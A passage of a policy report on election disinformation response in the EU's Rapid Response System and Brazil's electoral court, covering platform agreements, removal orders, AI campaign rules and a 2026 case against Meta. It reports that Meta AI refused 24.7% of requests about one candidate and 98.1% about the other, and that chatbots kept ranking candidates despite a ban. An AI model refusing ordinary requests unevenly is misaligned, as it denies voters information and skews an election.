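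Google did worse. When Political Capital reported 15 advertisements with substantially the same content as ones Meta had already removed, Google removed none and sent no written reply. TikTok quickly closed a report about a network of 105 accounts, saying it had found no violations. It may have been right, but it gave no explanation, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had properly reviewed the report.

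Like the American researchers with their tickets in 2020, Meta seems to have treated each item as a separate case, even when an advertisement contained a video the company had already stopped. To fix this, Meta would have needed to block the video itself, or the people paying to run it, rather than reply faster.

The operation does not seem to have achieved its presumed aim, because the Tisza candidate won the constituency and Tisza won the election. In July 2026 EDMO described the RRS as useful mainly for testing how platforms perform and exposing their shortcomings. Those uses are valuable, but much less so than stopping a false claim before people vote.

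### The quarrel over the Hungarian activation

The system's activation became a campaign issue. Csaba Dömötör, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, called it "a clear interference into Hungarian elections" meant to help Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, according to XpatLoop's *Facebook Blockade?* (2026). The system opened in mid-March, about four weeks before the vote, as it is meant to do for every national election in the EU, so the timing does not support the idea that Brussels singled Hungary out.

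MCC Brussels, a conservative think tank, made the more substantial charge that the flaggers depend on public money and are partisan. The European Conservative's *Brussels' Rapid Response System* (2026) relays the think tank's list of signatories with EU or government funding. The list includes DRI, Reporters Without Borders and Alliance4Europe, which published *The Enforcement Gap* with Political Capital. Some critics went further. Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on 'disinformation' ahead of Hungary elections* wrongly said that the system let Brussels require platforms to act.

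The critics are right that EU money is involved. EDMO's hubs work under EU funding calls, and on 31 March 2026, while the Hungarian channel was open, the Commission signed a €5 million grant agreement to support fact-checkers in the EU and beyond. Some of the critics also had interests. Daily News Hungary's *TikTok now warns users of Hungarian government-related content* reported that TikTok applied its label for Hungarian government-related accounts to Mandiner, a magazine whose chief staff writer condemned the activation, and to the parent institution of MCC Brussels.

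Funding alone does not show that the flaggers were biased. Their choice of targets is better evidence, but it is ambiguous. Most of the fake accounts that DRI found in Germany promoted or impersonated politicians linked to the far-right AfD. In Romania, about a third supported the nationalist Călin Georgescu, while others imitated his rivals. These figures could reflect bias in where the researchers looked, or who was running the most fake accounts. To tell which, an outsider would need to see what the flaggers found and chose not to report.

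A more damaging allegation, if accurate, comes from an anonymous timeline, *EU Election Interference in Romania*. It cites TikTok documents in which the reason for an RRS flag in December 2024 was "Propaganda for Călin Georgescu". Supporting a candidate is not in itself disinformation, so a notice with no better reason than that would justify the critics' suspicion.

Regnier replied for the Commission that the system is voluntary and helps its members flag possible interference quickly. EDMO added that decisions about content belong only to the platforms, but conceded that secrecy had done harm. It said the platforms had insisted on sharing as little as possible outside the Task-force, and that both "legitimate concerns" and outright lies had grown in the resulting uncertainty.

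EDMO now asks its hubs to announce that they are taking part, list their notices online and publish the platforms' responses after the vote. It says this happened in Hungary, Malta and Cyprus in 2026. The lists need only describe each notice in general terms, not every post it covered, and notices are listed under the hub's name, so readers can't tell which member sent them. EDMO reasonably wants to protect its members from harassment, but this would still only partly answer the Mandiner writer, who had asked who was doing the checking and which posts were coming down.

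It is also unclear how voluntary the platforms' cooperation is. The US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) calls the EU's codes "allegedly voluntary". The Commission chairs the Task-force, receives the flaggers' notices in aggregate, and is solely responsible for supervising how the largest platforms deal with election risks, according to the Hungarian media regulator NMHH's *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026). A cautious company might well remove a borderline post to stay on good terms with the Commission. In Hungary, however, Google left up all 15 advertisements even though its own rules banned them.

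### The platform outside the system

Twitter belonged to the Code in early 2023, according to EU Reporter's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*. By the 2024 European elections the platform, now called X, had left, so EDMO had to contact it separately. Two of the four notices led to partial removals or bans, and X did not answer the other two. Four notices are a very small sample, but the platforms inside the system answered every notice they received.

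This gap matters more in some countries than in others. X had about 790,000 monthly users in Hungary in late 2025, compared with 7.1 million for Facebook and 8.5 million for YouTube. The gap mattered more in Germany, where X's owner, Elon Musk, used the platform to campaign for the AfD before the 2025 election. In July 2026 German authorities identified a Russian-linked network of automated accounts on X that was using videos with the logos of well-known news outlets to spread invented stories about candidates in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. The RRS was poorly suited to that case because X was not a member and the system normally covers only European and national elections, though the Commission has asked signatories to include regional votes where possible.

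X remains subject to the DSA whether or not it signs the Code. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms. Two weeks later, X and six other companies took part in a stress test run by the Commission and Germany's regulator. Officials presented invented emergencies, including deepfakes and coordinated fake accounts, to see how quickly each company could respond. X's representatives also met the Hungarian regulator before the 2026 election. X evidently engages with regulators when they contact it, but fact-checkers have no comparable power over the company.

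## The case for a court that can order removal, as tried in Brazil from 2019 to 2024

When X left two of four notices unanswered during the 2024 European elections, the fact-checkers who had sent them could do nothing about it. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) can ask a platform to review a post, but it can also order the company to remove it, fine the company for every hour of delay and, under a rule from October 2022, cut off public access to the service.

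The TSE runs elections, writes the detailed rules on campaigning, including online, and decides cases under those rules. Three of its seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court. Electoral judges have what Brazilians call police power, which lets them stop unlawful campaigning without waiting for anyone to sue. No body in the United States or the EU combines these jobs.

Supporters of the arrangement point to the 2018 election, when false claims about rigged voting machines targeted the electoral court (TSE) itself and its remedies came too late. On polling day, Fernando Francischini, a candidate in the state of Paraná, said in a live online broadcast that rigged machines were refusing votes for Jair Bolsonaro. The TSE did not strip him of the seat he won until October 2021, after he had held it for more than two and a half years. Supporters add that a platform can ignore a request that carries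 no penalty.

An electoral court also has some advantages over the researchers and fact-checkers who flag content in other countries. It knows how its own voting machines work, so it can quickly answer false claims about them. It gives reasons for its orders, and the company or the user can appeal them, which they could not do with an official's private email.

The obvious objection to letting the court order removal is that many of the claims it judges are about itself. Osorio, Barcelos and colleagues (2022) write in *Counter Disinformation Program Focused on the 2020 Elections*, the TSE's own report on its 2020 work, that the programme aimed to counter harm to the "image and credibility" of the electoral courts, as well as to the elections. A fact-checker can also be wrong about the TSE, but its own reputation doesn't depend on whether a claim about the court is true.

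### A programme built on partnerships

The TSE launched the programme on 30 August 2019, more than a year before the 2020 municipal elections. The programme relied mainly on persuasion. By the end of 2020 it had 66 partners, including platforms, phone companies, research groups and nine fact-checking organisations. One of the research groups was the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which was also working for the Election Integrity Partnership in the United States in autumn 2020.

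A committee of eight TSE staff triaged reports from partners, regional electoral courts, monitoring software and the public. It accepted only claims about the voting process and the institutions that run it. It left out falsehoods about candidates and parties to avoid interfering in the contest, and it set aside even harsh criticism of the court. For the claims it accepted, it could publish a correction, ask the fact-checkers to review them, notify a platform, or inform prosecutors or the police.

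In one case, a phishing message on WhatsApp claimed that a government scheme called "Voting at Home" would let people vote by phone. Several regional courts reported it, so the committee knew it was spreading in more than one state.

The committee requested removal only in extreme cases, such as posts that might keep people from voting, incited violence or misused the court's official symbols. One platform's channel accepted only removal requests, so the committee attached a note asking the platform to use milder measures if it could.

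The court was best placed to correct the rumours, but its own technical trouble made that harder by giving people a reason to believe them. On 15 November 2020, the day of the first round, the count ran about two and a half hours late, the official voter app faltered and hackers published administrative data taken from the court. None of this affected the votes, but the committee logged 357 reports in the 13 days after the first round, compared with 115 before it.

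In August 2021 the TSE made the programme permanent because false claims about the voting system kept circulating between elections. In February 2022 it added a dedicated unit to counter disinformation and improve the image of the electoral courts. That June it opened SIADE, an alert system through which anyone could report false claims about the election, networks of fake accounts, threats or hate speech.

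The last addition was a coordination centre, the CIEDDE, which the TSE created in 2024 to link itself, the regional courts, other public bodies and the platforms in real time. The TSE's *Anexo Portaria nº 386 de 27 de maio de 2024* (2024), the centre's manual of procedures, lets citizens, member public bodies, regional courts and partner institutions file alerts.

### What the platforms agreed to

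The TSE signed a memorandum of understanding with each major platform before the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024. Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) compared the texts in *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais*, a study from the Brazilian research institute IDP. Much of the content hardly changed, including the platforms' promises to direct users to official voting information and to train court staff, but the terms for handling reports changed a good deal.

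| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Facebook and Instagram, Google, TikTok, Twitter, WhatsApp | 13 services, including Telegram | Google, Kwai, LinkedIn, Meta, Telegram, TikTok, X |
| How the TSE sent reports | Separate arrangements with WhatsApp, TikTok and Twitter; nothing new at Facebook or Google | Some route at every company studied | Mostly through SIADE |
| How the company judged them | WhatsApp looked for mass messaging; TikTok took reports of content that might endanger the election | By its own rules | By its own rules and, for Meta, the applicable law |
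| Time allowed | No set deadline | No set deadline | 24 hours for Meta; TikTok and X also aimed for 24 hours |

In 2022 the platforms were careful to keep the final decision on removal, and none promised to remove what the court reported. WhatsApp's memorandum stated that the reports were for information only, created no legal duty to remove anything and did not prove an electoral offence. TikTok had agreed in 2020 to receive reports of content that might damage the election, but its 2022 text covered content that might break TikTok's own rules instead.

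The 2024 texts gave the court a larger role. TSE staff would sort the alerts, compare each one with a public collection of the court's past rulings, and forward those that looked unlawful, with the exact URL. A company that could not finish its review within 24 hours had to tell the court.

These reports were still flags, which the company could refuse. But it now knew that the country's electoral court thought the post might be illegal, and it could read the earlier rulings behind that opinion. If it refused, it risked a later order from the same court.

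Pontalti and colleagues favour this kind of cooperation and want firmer duties for platforms. But they describe the memoranda as an early and incomplete form of shared regulation, mainly because outsiders cannot tell what effect the memoranda had.

### How Telegram came to sign

At the start of 2022 Telegram had no office in Brazil and had not responded to the TSE's attempts to contact it. In March, Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered a nationwide block on the app because the company had not complied with court orders in a separate case. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, apologised and blamed missed emails. The company carried out the outstanding orders and named a representative in Brazil, and Moraes lifted the block within days. Telegram joined the TSE's programme later that month and signed a cooperation agreement in May.

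*Permanent Action Program Against Disinformation in the Electoral Court* (2024), the TSE's report on the 2022 elections, counts the agreement among the court's achievements and describes it as Telegram's first with any electoral body. Formally, the agreement was as voluntary as the others.

The order came from the Supreme Court, not the TSE, and it did not concern the memorandum. Telegram might eventually have signed the memorandum without the order, as the other platforms did. But the company had ignored the TSE for months and began cooperating within days of nearly losing access to Brazil. Moraes was the TSE's vice-president at the time, so Telegram had little reason to treat the two courts as unrelated. The Supreme Court showed in 2024 that it would carry out such a threat, when it kept X blocked in Brazil for more than five weeks.

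The TSE gained a contact at Telegram and an official channel that reached about 375,000 users. The agreement's effect on false claims on the app is less clear. Less than 1% of the alerts about misleading content in 2022 concerned Telegram, but this may only be because few people reported what they saw in its groups.

### An order with a clock

On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off between Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the TSE unanimously gave itself much stronger powers in its *Resolução nº 23.714* (2022). Moraes, by then the court's president, had proposed the resolution. He argued mainly that when the court ruled a post unlawful, the same material would reappear at another web address, where the ruling did not apply.

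He also said that the court was receiving an average of 506 disinformation reports a day, and that reports sent to platforms had risen by 1,671% since 2020. The comparison with 2020 is not very informative, because that year's elections were municipal and the TSE did not yet have a general alert system. The timing of the reports is more informative, since about 47% had arrived in the 12 days after the first round.

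The resolution bans publishing or sharing claims about the electoral process that are "known to be untrue" or seriously out of context, if they harm its integrity. It gives the court these powers:

- The TSE can order a platform, in a decision with reasons, to remove a specific web address immediately. Fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour (about US$19,000 to US$29,000 at the time) start two hours after the company receives the order. From two days before the vote until three days after it, they start after one hour.
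- The TSE's president can extend a ruling by the full court to identical content elsewhere, by listing the new addresses. The fines apply again.
- The court can temporarily suspend accounts that regularly publish false or out-of-context claims about the electoral process, and stop their owners from opening new ones.
- If a platform repeatedly disobeys, the president can suspend access to the whole service for up to 24 hours. The suspension doubles with each further breach, and the text leaves unclear whether the 24-hour limit still applies.

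A platform that receives an order at noon and removes the post at 5 p.m. would owe three hours of fines on an ordinary campaign day, or R$300,000 to R$450,000. On election day it would owe four hours, or R$400,000 to R$600,000. Brasil de Fato reported that the stricter period continued after the vote because campaigns against the voting machines and the result, usually promoted in pro-Bolsonaro networks, tended to come at that time.

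The power to extend a ruling addresses a problem that flaggers elsewhere could not solve. A TSE president could have covered every copy of Hungary's returning Facebook advertisements with one short order, but someone would still have had to find the copies, because the order must list each address. The rule saves the court from deciding the same question again, but it does not speed up detection.

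Suspending an account is much more serious than removing a post because it silences whatever else the person would have said, including lawful comment on the election, when they most want to speak. The rule's trigger, regular publication of false or out-of-context claims, also leaves the court a lot of discretion.

The resolution soon faced a constitutional challenge, but the Supreme Court refused to suspend it. According to Pontalti and colleagues, the judges held that the TSE had stayed within its rule-making power and that the measure was not general prior censorship, because it applied only to protecting the integrity of elections and built on existing electoral law. The ruling settled the legal position, but the Supreme Court was not entirely separate from the TSE, since three of the seven judges who had adopted the resolution sat on both courts.

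The TSE counted more than 100 rulings on disinformation against democratic and electoral institutions after the resolution came out. Some critics have accused the court of issuing excessive or informal orders.

### Duties without an order

The 2022 rules still depended on the court finding a post and ruling on it. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) requires platforms to act before any judge gets involved.

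Article 9-D applies to any platform that carries political or electoral content. The company must take steps to prevent or reduce the spread of "notoriously untrue" or seriously out-of-context claims that could harm the electoral process, and must disclose those steps. The steps include suitable content rules, working channels for complaints, changes to recommendation systems and, in election years, an assessment of the service's effect on the election. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes similar duties.

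Article 9-D requires more than the EU law does for individual posts. When a platform detects such an unlawful claim, or a user reports one, the platform must immediately stop any paid promotion of the post, cut off the income from it and block access to it. The platform must also investigate the accounts involved. If it was paid to promote the claim, the court can make it run a correction free of charge, on the same scale as the original promotion.

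Article 9-E adds the penalty. During the election period, platforms share civil and administrative liability if they fail to remove content immediately in any of five categories:

- anti-democratic acts that break certain articles of the criminal code;
- notoriously untrue or seriously out-of-context claims that harm the electoral process;
- serious and immediate threats of violence against electoral staff or court buildings;
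- hate speech, including racism and Nazi ideology;
- AI-made or manipulated content without the required label.

In most cases, Brazil's general internet law of 2014 made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. The Supreme Court widened that liability in 2025 but excluded electoral rules from its decision.

Under article 9-E, the platform that left up the flagged Alder County post as an honest mistake would be liable if the court later disagreed. It sets no matching penalty for taking down a lawful post, so a cautious company will remove anything doubtful. Deciding whether a claim is "seriously out of context" takes judgement, and the platform has to do it at once.

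Morais and Tonin, two legal scholars, welcome the resolution's requirement that platforms keep public archives of political advertisements, but raise concerns about free expression and the responsibility it places on companies. Pontalti and colleagues approve of the move towards prevention but object that the duties don't vary with a platform's size. They suggest stricter duties, including yearly independent audits, for services with many users in Brazil.

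The 2024 resolution also regulates AI in campaigns. Article 9-B requires campaigns that use AI-generated images, sound or video to state clearly that the material is fabricated or manipulated and to name the technology used. The notice goes at the start of a recording, on an image as a watermark, or on every page of a printed leaflet. Routine touch-ups, logos and the usual montages of candidates standing together need no label. Campaigns may use chatbots, but not to impersonate the candidate or any other real person.

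Article 9-C bans the use of synthetic audio or video to help or harm a candidate by creating, replacing or altering the face or voice of any person, living, dead or fictional. The ban applies even if the content is labeled or the person consents, so a candidate may not clone her own voice to greet voters in a language she does not speak. The companies that signed the 2024 accord on AI and elections agreed only to address deceptive content, so their commitment would not cover this harmless greeting.

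The ban is easy to apply because a judge does not have to decide whether anyone was fooled. It also puts the risk on the people who gain from a deepfake, because a candidate who breaks the rule can lose their registration or, after winning, their seat. A platform cannot threaten a comparable penalty. For 2026, the TSE added a rule on AI content that shows candidates or public figures, whether or not it is labelled, covering the period from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it.

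The resolution also improved the public record of the court's decisions. Articles 9-F and 9-G set up a searchable collection of TSE rulings on false claims about elections, including rulings that refused removal. Lower electoral judges must follow those rulings when they encounter the same content or copies edited slightly to avoid detection. The public can read the full decision and see how much engagement the post had when it was removed. The court keeps the post itself and the author's technical data under seal.

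A Brazilian voter can find out why the TSE ordered a removal. The court forwards many more alerts to platforms without ordering removal, and those alerts leave no comparable record.

### What the court's figures count

The TSE and its coordination centre published figures for all three elections, but each set measures something different.

| Election | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
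| 2020 | Reports of WhatsApp accounts suspected of mass messaging | 5,229 received, 5,022 sent to WhatsApp |
| 2020 | Valid accounts that WhatsApp identified from those reports | 1,042 banned out of 3,527 |
| 2020 | Reports of false claims about the voting process | 752 reviewed, 210 sent to platforms or websites, 506 dismissed |
| 2022 | Alerts of every kind, 21 June 2022 to 23 March 2023 | 43,559 received, 26,285 forwarded |
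| 2022 | Reports to Facebook and Instagram during the campaign | Over 530, with Meta acting on about 85% |
| 2022 | Links reported to TikTok | 106 removed out of 128 |
| 2024 | Alerts of every kind, 4 June to 27 October | 5,250 received |

In the 2020 cases, WhatsApp checked whether accounts were behaving like bulk senders and banned those that were, about 30% of the valid accounts. It did not read the messages. This approach avoids most arguments about truth, since the company could ban an account without forming a view of its politics.

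The committee dismissed 506 cases in 2020, which suggests that it took its limits seriously. In 272 cases nobody could have fact-checked the claim, 90 fell outside the programme's scope, and 144 had attracted so little attention that a response might only have spread the claim.

The TSE was less careful with the numbers in its report on 2022. The report puts the increase in alerts since 2020 at 566% in one place and 733% in another. The higher figure compares every kind of alert in 2022 with a 2020 form that accepted only reports of mass messaging. Reports of mass messaging alone fell slightly, from 5,229 to 5,145, even though the later count covers more months. The court also says the 26,285 alerts it forwarded were 68% of the total, but they were 60%.

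These figures do not support the claim that platforms ignored requests that carried no penalty. Meta and TikTok acted on more than four-fifths of the reports for which results exist, and most of that period came before the October resolution. Meta's 85% overstates removals, because it also counts warnings, labels and referrals to fact-checkers. More importantly, the Meta and TikTok results cover only about 660 reports and links, while the court forwarded 26,285 alerts, and nobody has published what happened to the rest. Moraes's argument about copies and the need for a fast answer in the last days before a vote make a stronger case for orders.

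According to CIEDDE's *Dados consolidados*, WhatsApp accounted for 33% of alerts in 2024, Instagram for 27% and Facebook for 15%. Another 18% concerned independent websites or services not on the centre's list, which an agreement with the big platforms does little to reach. The total number of alerts was about a seventh of what SIADE had received between its launch and the run-off in 2022. Local elections probably produced fewer claims about the national voting system, but people may also have been less inclined to report them.

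Pontalti and colleagues found no published figures for 2024 on how often the platforms replied or what they did, so the public cannot know whether the companies met the 24-hour target the memoranda set that year.

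## Brazil's 2026 election, the AI companies and the order against Meta

Brazilians voted for president again on 4 October 2026, with a run-off on 25 October between President Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president. The TSE prepared by renewing its agreements with the platforms and writing its first rules on what AI companies' chatbots may tell voters. During the campaign, it ordered Meta to correct and explain its systems, which is much harder than ordering a company to remove a post.

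### The July memoranda

On 16 July the TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, met representatives of Google, Kwai, LinkedIn, Meta, Telegram, TikTok and X, as Correio Braziliense (2026) reported. The companies joined the court's permanent programme against disinformation by signing a standard form, and each also agreed a memorandum adapted to its service. In a speech, Nunes Marques argued that the two sides complement each other, because platforms know how their services work and can act quickly, while the court offers official information, legal authority and due process.

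Under its memorandum with Google (TSE, 2026), the TSE sends reports through SIADE, its alert system, and must give the exact web address of each post. Google reviews the post under its own policies, with no deadline. Court orders go by a separate route, so Google should not mistake a report for an order. Either side can leave at any time by writing to the other. Otherwise, the agreement ends on 31 December 2026. The TSE must publish the agreement's full text on its website.

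Four other memoranda follow the same outline but differ on how reports arrive and how the company judges them.

| Company | How the TSE sends reports | What the company checks them against | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SIADE | Its own policies | None |
| LinkedIn | SIADE, with an email for each new report | Its own policies | None |
| X | An email address at X | Its own rules only | 24 hours |
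| Kwai | SIADE | The TSE's rules on campaigning | None |
| Telegram | SIADE | The TSE's rules on campaigning | None |

The TSE's agreement with LinkedIn keeps the 2024 arrangement, in which court staff check each report against past rulings before forwarding it. LinkedIn also promised to remove fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behaviour when it finds them, and to publish its half-yearly transparency report in Portuguese.

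In its agreement with the TSE, X promises to receive and process reports within 24 hours but concedes little else. It may respond by limiting a post's reach, labelling it, removing it or suspending the account. Both sides accept that such a step does not confirm that the user broke electoral law. X also offers Community Notes, which let users add context to a post, but its staff cannot edit the notes or control when they appear. A 24-hour limit would be too slow for an election-day falsehood like the Alder County post.

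Kwai and Telegram accepted a standard that the TSE wrote. The TSE sends Kwai reports of conduct that may break the court's resolution on campaigning, including the 2026 changes, and its agreement with Telegram uses nearly the same words. Neither company promises to remove anything, but their reviewers are supposed to consider Brazilian electoral rules as well as the companies' own terms of service.

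X and Telegram each obtained a clause protecting them from penalties if they fail to do what their memorandum describes. But the court's binding rules still make platforms liable for leaving up certain kinds of post. A company that has received a SIADE report about a post can hardly argue later that it did not know about it.

Publishing these texts lets any Brazilian read the terms, which answers part of the complaint about secret channels that critics made in Europe. It does not make the reports themselves public, and Kwai's memorandum requires both sides to agree before either discloses information from their joint work.

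### What the AI companies signed

NovoEste's *Eleições* (2026), a story from the public news agency Agência Brasil, also named the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as signatories. Contado's *TSE e big techs se unem para combater fake News* (2026) named the same three. But Correio Braziliense listed only the seven platforms at the 16 July meeting.

NovoEste described a single agreement among all ten companies, which can't be quite right, because the platforms signed separate texts. It also attributed no specific promise to any of the AI companies. They may have signed only the form for joining the programme, in which case it is unclear whether they agreed to receive SIADE reports.

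OpenAI's commitments are clearer because it filed a compliance plan with the court on 16 August, the day official campaigning began. The TSE's 2026 rules require such plans from certain online services, and a TSE order dated 27 July set out how to present them.

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) accepts that the duties on AI systems apply to ChatGPT, including its web search, voice conversations, image generation and custom versions made by users. Those duties include stress tests and safeguards against favouring a candidate, recommending a vote or making sexual images of candidates. OpenAI adds that its safeguards cannot guarantee accurate answers or remove every risk.

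Elsewhere OpenAI drew the boundary narrowly:

- It placed its API, which lets other companies build products on its models, outside the plan's main scope, together with business and educational uses. A news site could therefore offer voters a chatbot based on an OpenAI model that the plan barely covers.
- It denied responsibility for apps from other companies that run inside ChatGPT, because it does not produce their content or control how they work.
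- It argued that shared conversations and websites built with ChatGPT do not turn it into a social network, so it need not meet the duties to moderate posts proactively and look for coordinated fake accounts.

OpenAI bans political ads, but it promised to answer the TSE's questions about any that appear anyway. The plan also gives the court a designated contact at the company, though the public version leaves out the details.

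X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) was filed under the same order. This is slightly surprising, because X does not allow paid political promotion in Brazil either. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a review of the new rules for three Brazilian civil society groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) read the requirement as applying only to companies that sell such promotion. They worried that a company could escape it by claiming to ban political advertisements while continuing to run them. They also noted that the rules did not clearly require anyone to publish the plans, and that the plans might therefore become a formality. At least two companies without political advertising have filed plans, and the public versions are online.

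### Rules for chatbots and synthetic media

The court approved the new AI rules on 2 March, according to *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026). The most unusual rules bar companies from letting AI systems such as chatbots rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even when the user asks. The systems also may not give political opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone indirectly. They may not create or alter images that show a candidate naked or in a sexual scene.

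Boselli and colleagues welcomed these bans, which several civil society groups had asked for. According to a survey they cite, nearly 10% of Brazilians already used chatbots as a source of information in 2025. A chatbot's false answer reaches one person in private, so rivals and journalists have no chance to correct it. Boselli and colleagues also argued that removing a fake nude after publication doesn't undo the humiliation, so the company whose tool can make one should be responsible for preventing it.

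The ban on ranking is hard to comply with. If a voter asks which candidates have the most detailed health policies, almost any useful answer will put someone first.

Chatbots kept ranking candidates after the rules came in. The MPF, Brazil's federal prosecution service, has results from a test of seven chatbots, all of which ranked or prioritised candidates in some answers. The average share of such answers rose from 66% before the rules to about 78% after. Meta AI went from 0% to 100%, Claude from 17% to 55% and ChatGPT from 82% to 91%, while Grok fell from 100% to 82% and DeepSeek from 73% to 36%. Companies were supposed to build the rule into their products, but it had no consistent effect on the answers. The test counted any degree of ranking, which is much broader than telling someone how to vote.

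Under a 2026 agreement with the research institute ITS Rio, Brazil's federal prosecutors, the MPF (2026), receive the results of a chatbot-monitoring project called "Boca de GPT" and contact the AI company if they find a breach. The company can then fix the product for every user at once, whereas with social media posts the process has to start again for each new copy.

Under the 2026 rules, the court no longer has to list the address of each of those copies. A platform that knows of a removal order must also take down posts that are identical or "substantially equivalent", without waiting for another order. Judges can also tell other platforms about the ruling so that they can act before the material spreads there. The rules move the search for copies from the court to the companies, which have better tools for it. The companies must also decide whether an altered post, or one that quotes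 the original to criticise it, is close enough to count as equivalent.

Boselli and colleagues were more doubtful about two other changes.

One rule bans new AI-made content showing candidates or public figures in the days around the vote. The court presumably had in mind a case from Buenos Aires in 2025, when a fake video published hours before the vote showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn. But Brazil had already banned deepfakes at all times, and its electoral courts had not settled what the word covers. If it covers any synthetic change to a person's face or voice, as a literal reading suggests, the new ban adds little. The ban matters much more if the word covers only realistic fakes.

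The other change lets a judge reverse the burden of proof when the complainant would find it too hard to show that someone manipulated a video. The person who posted it must then explain how and at what stage they used AI, and show that the information is true. Someone who filmed a real event on a phone may be unable to prove they did not use AI, and someone who shared another person's video may not know how it was made. Boselli and colleagues warned that campaigns could exploit this to make rivals spend time defending authentic footage.

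A platform that removes certain kinds of unlawful paid promotion must also tell the user why and allow an appeal, and the user can ask a court to restore the post. Boselli and colleagues called these protections a pioneering step in electoral rules but regretted that they covered so few removals.

### More alerts and far more lawsuits

SIADE received 16,775 alerts between 16 August and the week before the run-off, according to PB Agora's *Aprenda como denunciar desinformação eleitoral ao TSE* (2026). That is more than three times the total for the 2024 municipal elections, but less than half the number received between the system's launch and the run-off in 2022. However, the 2022 count began almost two months earlier in the year and included the final week.

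The figure covers only the alerts people sent in, and it leaves out the last days before the run-off. It does not show how many alerts the court forwarded, how many posts the platforms removed, or how long any of this took. As in 2024, the public knows roughly how many alerts came in but not whether the channel worked.

Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, counted 9,571 cases about disinformation and unlawful digital campaigning by 1 October, compared with about 3,400 in the same period of 2022. Most concerned unlawful campaigning on social media and elsewhere online, including paid promotion. Disinformation and digital campaigning cases together rose from 4.1% to 11.4% of all electoral cases. These percentages imply a total of roughly 83,000 electoral cases in each period, so disputes about online activity increased while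 the overall number of electoral cases stayed about the same.

Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) reports that the TSE had recorded 804 actions by 22 October, the most in its history, and that deepfakes and the campaigns' WhatsApp channels were among the main difficulties.

Lawsuits can increase without an increase in disinformation, because the 2024 and 2026 rules created new things to sue over. Campaigns also have good reason to prefer a lawsuit to an alert, since a judge can order removal and impose a fine. But each case takes a judge's time, and a court's power to issue binding orders will attract more cases. The orders also did not remove all unlawful material from the platforms. Melo (2026), in *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação*, found unlawful political advertisements still running on voting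 day.

### The complaint against Meta

The most important case concerned how Meta's own systems treated the candidates. Lula's coalition, Brasil Pronto pra Mais, complained that Meta was limiting the reach of posts by the coalition and its supporters while favouring Flávio Bolsonaro. It also accused Meta of wrongly restricting the coalition's advertising account, leaving AI-made content unlabelled, running political advertisements that only campaigns and parties may buy, and failing to deal with a network of suspected fake profiles.

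At the hearing, the coalition's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, said Meta called everything a mistake but never explained why the mistakes affected only one side (Richter, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*).

Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze, who was handling the case, granted part of the coalition's request as an urgent measure, and the full court confirmed his decision. The order required Meta to follow seventeen instructions until the end of the run-off, with a fine for each day it failed to comply. It was based on the duty of care that the TSE had placed on platforms in 2024. None of the instructions required Meta to judge whether a political claim was true.

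Parts of the order required Meta to stop certain practices, such as reducing the reach of political posts without a legal reason. Others required it to repair damage, for example by delivering advertisements that the campaign had paid for but Meta had not shown. Several required it to provide information. Meta also had to finish investigating 255 suspected fake profiles, check the AI labels on 1,204 posts, have people review automated restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts, and make Meta AI apply the same criterion to both candidates.

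The data Meta provided in response to that last instruction showed that Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other before Meta corrected the problem. The court did not state in its summary of the judgment which candidate had the higher refusal rate.

With a gap that large, voters could easily use Meta AI to learn about one candidate but almost never about the other. The cause can't be determined from the gap alone. It could have arisen because engineers trying to obey the ban on favouring candidates blocked one name more thoroughly than the other, or because someone wanted this result. Anyone could have noticed the difference by asking Meta AI about both men, but only Meta could count the refusals.

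### Late and partial compliance

Bellizze compared what Meta had done with each instruction. The TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) gives these results:

| Finding | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Meta complied | Lift the wrongful restrictions on the coalition's advertising account; deliver the advertisements it had paid for; check the labels on the 1,204 posts; limit non-recommendation to official profiles |
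| Meta complied late | Suspend advertisements that the buyers had no right to place; finish investigating the suspected fake profiles; provide information about other people's accounts |
| Meta complied in part | Stop reducing the reach of political posts; have people review advertising restrictions and tell the campaigns about them; treat both candidates alike in Meta AI; fix the labelling of AI-made content; stop paid promotion on time; give full reports on suspended advertisements, complaints and technical data |
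| Meta did not comply | Report within 48 hours on the steps it had taken |

Meta complied only partly with the order, and much of the shortfall was a failure to prove what it had done. The central accusation concerned the reach of political posts, and Meta answered it only with general statements that it treated the candidates equally. About a fifth of the entries in its report on suspended advertisements were incomplete. Bellizze ruled that the consolidated report Meta supplied after the run-off could not replace the one due within 48 hours, and that Meta's own description of an instruction as complete did not bind the court.

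On 10 November all seven judges voted to fine Meta R$7.5 million, which Bellizze calculated as three days at R$500,000 and six days at R$1 million. He based the fine on Meta's conduct as a whole, citing its delays, its incomplete compliance and the lack of transparency in its submissions, some of which were in a foreign language, in aggregate figures or in generic statements. He rejected a further penalty for disrespecting the court (Macia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*).

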